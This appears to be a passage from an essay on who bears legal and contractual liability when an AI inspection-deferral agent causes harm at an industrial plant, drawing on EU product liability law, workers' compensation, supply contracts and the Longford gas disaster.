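1. The technician has to show a type of damage that the directive covers. Injury and medically recognised psychological harm count.
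2. The technician has to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the instructions, the foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after the sale.
3. The technician has to show that the defect caused the injury.

The company that runs the plant can't use these rules to recover its own losses. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The supply contract therefore determines whether the company can recover the €50,000 loss from a seized bearing.

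One wrong deferral wouldn't prove a defect if the supplier had honestly stated an error rate of 0.2% and that rate was acceptable for the use. The supplier would be in a much weaker position if its agent was right only 97% of the time when it reported 99.9% confidence.

Few technicians could prove this alone, so the directive makes proof easier. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the supplier doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The supplier can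 try to rebut each of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule covers evidence that the defendant holds. If the technician sues the supplier but the plant holds the gate's logs, the technician may have to use other national procedures to get them.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They can't use this defence if the defect came from an update under their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. This matters for agents because suppliers often keep changing the model after the sale.

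EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Unless someone later modifies it substantially, an agent sold in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. A directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another, so if a country misses the deadline, an injured person there has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. A supplier that sells across Europe therefore has to check each country's law.

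### Claims against the employer

The Product Liability Directive doesn't help someone who wants to sue the plant for using an agent carelessly. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would in some cases have let courts presume that a user's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output, and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year. Claims of careless use now depend on each country's ordinary negligence rules.

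Under Directive 89/391/EEC, employers have long had a duty to ensure the safety and health of their workers in every aspect of their work. Bringing in outside experts does not release them from this duty, and neither do the workers' own safety obligations. The plant operator therefore can't satisfy a safety inspector by showing that the integrator chose the half-life or that the maintenance engineer pressed "approve".

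That directive leaves compensation to national law. In Germany, for example, employer-funded accident insurance pays injured workers regardless of who was at fault, and in return workers usually can't sue their employer for the injury.

Workers' compensation in the United States, which is mostly state law, makes a similar trade. The burned technician would receive medical costs and part of the lost wages without proving fault, but usually couldn't sue the employer for negligence. The technician could still sue the supplier under state product liability law for pain and the rest of the lost wages. The technician's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to blame the supplier's design, and the supplier has a strong reason to blame the plant's settings. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, while the new EU directive explicitly includes it.

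### Contracts and insurance

The supply contract usually matters more than product liability law for losses without an injury. Suppose the pump plant pays its supplier €80,000 a year, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees and excludes lost production. If a bearing seizes and the plant loses €5,000 in parts and labour and €45,000 in production, it can claim at most the €5,000, even if the supplier was clearly at fault.

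If the solvent fire causes €2 million in damage and €3 million in lost production, the supplier pays no more than €80,000, or 1.6% of the total. The plant's insurance might cover everything above a €250,000 deductible. An insurer that has paid a claim can normally recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but it has only the rights that the plant had. The cap in the contract therefore also limits what the insurer can recover from the supplier, and the plant should tell the insurer about the cap before signing. The plant should also check whether the policy excludes losses caused by AI.

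Suppliers often add a disclaimer that customers must verify the agent's output. For an agent sold to defer inspections on its own, the disclaimer contradicts the product's purpose and in practice shifts the blame to the reviewer. The preamble to the new EU directive states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also prevents a supplier from excluding its liability to the injured technician, but it generally lets two companies decide how to split the cost between themselves. If the plant has promised to reimburse the supplier for such claims, it can end up paying for a claim the technician wins against the supplier.

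The claims of gas customers at Longford show how a contract can affect people who never signed it. A business, a household user and a worker sent home for lack of gas represented the customers, according to the Federal Court of Australia. Esso in turn made claims against state bodies. An early ruling by the same court, *Johnson Tiles Pty Ltd v Esso Australia Ltd* (2000), considered whether a contract clause excluding liability also prevents a company from owing a duty of care to people outside the contract.

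The customers lost most of their case. Energy News Bulletin's *Esso wins Longford court battle* reports that a judge ruled Esso was not liable in negligence for their economic losses but allowed claims for property damage. Esso's chairman welcomed the result and pointed out that the company's contracts had been with the state, not the users. About 500 businesses later shared A$32 million for physical damage such as spoiled goods, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Longford costs Esso $32 million in compo*. Hopkins puts the damage to industry at more than A$1 billion, so the settlement covered at most about 3% of it. Insurers bore much of the rest.

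### When a plant changes the supplier's default

Suppose the supplier ships the agent with a 30-day half-life for technicians' notes and documents a tested range of 15 to 60 days. The supplier has little ground to object if the plant chooses 45 days, which is within that range, but if the plant chooses 90, the supplier may refuse warranty claims and argue that the plant caused an accident.

The change could also turn whoever made it into a manufacturer under the new directive. Where product safety law doesn't set its own test, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Raising the half-life to 90 days might meet both. The EU AI Act has a separate test, so the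 same change could be substantial under one law but not the other.

A person who modifies a product becomes liable only after making it available on the market or putting it into service. An integrator that sells the altered agent to other plants clearly meets this condition. It is less clear whether a plant that changes a setting for its own use does too.

These rules can discourage a plant from correcting an unsafe setting. If the supplier's default is a dangerous 90 days and the plant keeps it, the default looks like the supplier's defect. If the plant changes it to 50 days, which is better but still too long, the supplier can point out that the plant chose the value. But keeping a setting it knows to be unsafe gives the plant little protection, because it still has duties to its workers. The plant should ask the supplier to confirm in writing that the new value is within the tested range,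 then make the change.

### Three rules for assigning responsibility

Responsibility could go to whoever set the threshold, to whoever had the authority and means to correct it, or always to the plant operator. Which party is responsible often depends on which of these three rules is applied.

| Case | Whoever set the value | Whoever could have corrected it | Plant operator in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
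| The supplier ships a 90-day half-life and nobody changes it | Supplier | Supplier, and plant managers who could see and change it | Plant operator |
| The integrator raises the half-life without approval | Integrator | IT staff who ignored the mismatch, or the manager who left the integrator's access open | Plant operator |
| An engineer with 585 cases a month approves a bad deferral | Whoever set the gate's threshold | The manager who could have cut the queue or added staff | Plant operator |
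| An engineer approves 99.8% on good evidence and a rare error follows | The engineer | Perhaps nobody, unless later results gave a warning | Plant operator |
| A supplier's update spoils the calibration | Supplier | Supplier, and the plant if it could have held back the update | Plant operator |

The first rule is simple if the change log is good, and investigators can use it to find out whom to ask for an explanation. It works badly as a rule for blame, because it would punish the engineer who chose 99.8% carefully and excuse a manager who knew about a bad value and left it. It also fails when the harmful decision was to do nothing. The Royal Commission tried to find out who had postponed or dropped the hazard study at Gas Plant 1, but nobody would accept responsibility for the decision.

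Under the second rule, that matters less, because Esso's senior managers could have ordered the study whoever had dropped it. The rule is also fairer to reviewers because it doesn't count authority without the means to use it. An engineer who may refuse any deferral but has two minutes to read it isn't the right person to blame. Nor is the named owner that Kuntz recommends, if that owner can't get a budget for more reviewers or delay an update. Naming such an owner only shifts the blame from someone in the control room to someone in an office who also lacks the means to prevent the harm.

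But the second rule can apply to several people at once, and each can claim that another was better placed to act. Naumov and Tao (2025) study this problem mathematically in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, defining the gap as the set of outcomes for which no agent is individually responsible. They prove that, when everyone has perfect information, a procedure has no such gap only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group in effect picks one member to decide. The pump plant could meet this condition by letting the operations manager set the deferral threshold alone, but the safety engineer could then no longer veto a threshold set by a manager who is behind on production. Keeping that veto is reason enough to accept some shared responsibility.

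The third rule is best for injured people, because a burned technician doesn't have to work out whether the half-life or the threshold was wrong. The plant operator also chose to use the agent and benefits from it. The rule still needs a definition of the operator. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* reports that BHP was Esso's partner in the joint venture but did not run Longford, and that the Commission made no adverse findings against it. The operator must also be able to pay. In 1994, the Victorian company Denbo pleaded guilty to manslaughter after a worker died in a truck with faulty brakes, but it became insolvent and never paid the fine. Compulsory insurance would protect injured workers if the operator became insolvent.

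The third rule is weaker at preventing faults that start with the supplier. Suppose a calibration error raises the share of wrong deferrals from 0.2% to 1% at 30 plants, each with 1,000 deferrals a year. Each plant then has eight more wrong deferrals a year and loses €400,000, for a total of €12 million. A fix that costs the supplier €1 million is clearly worth making. But if the supplier pays for none of the losses, its only reasons to make the fix are its reputation and its contracts, and a single plant may attribute eight seized bearings to bad luck.

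The four kinds of accountability can follow different rules. The plant can compensate injured people first and then recover the money from the supplier where the supplier was at fault, which requires a contract with a liability cap well above €80,000. It can limit discipline to people who had the authority, time and information to prevent the harm. It can require whoever set a value to explain it, without presuming guilt. Regulators can look at the whole company, as the court did with Esso, and still prosecute a manager who knew of a danger and had the power to remove it.
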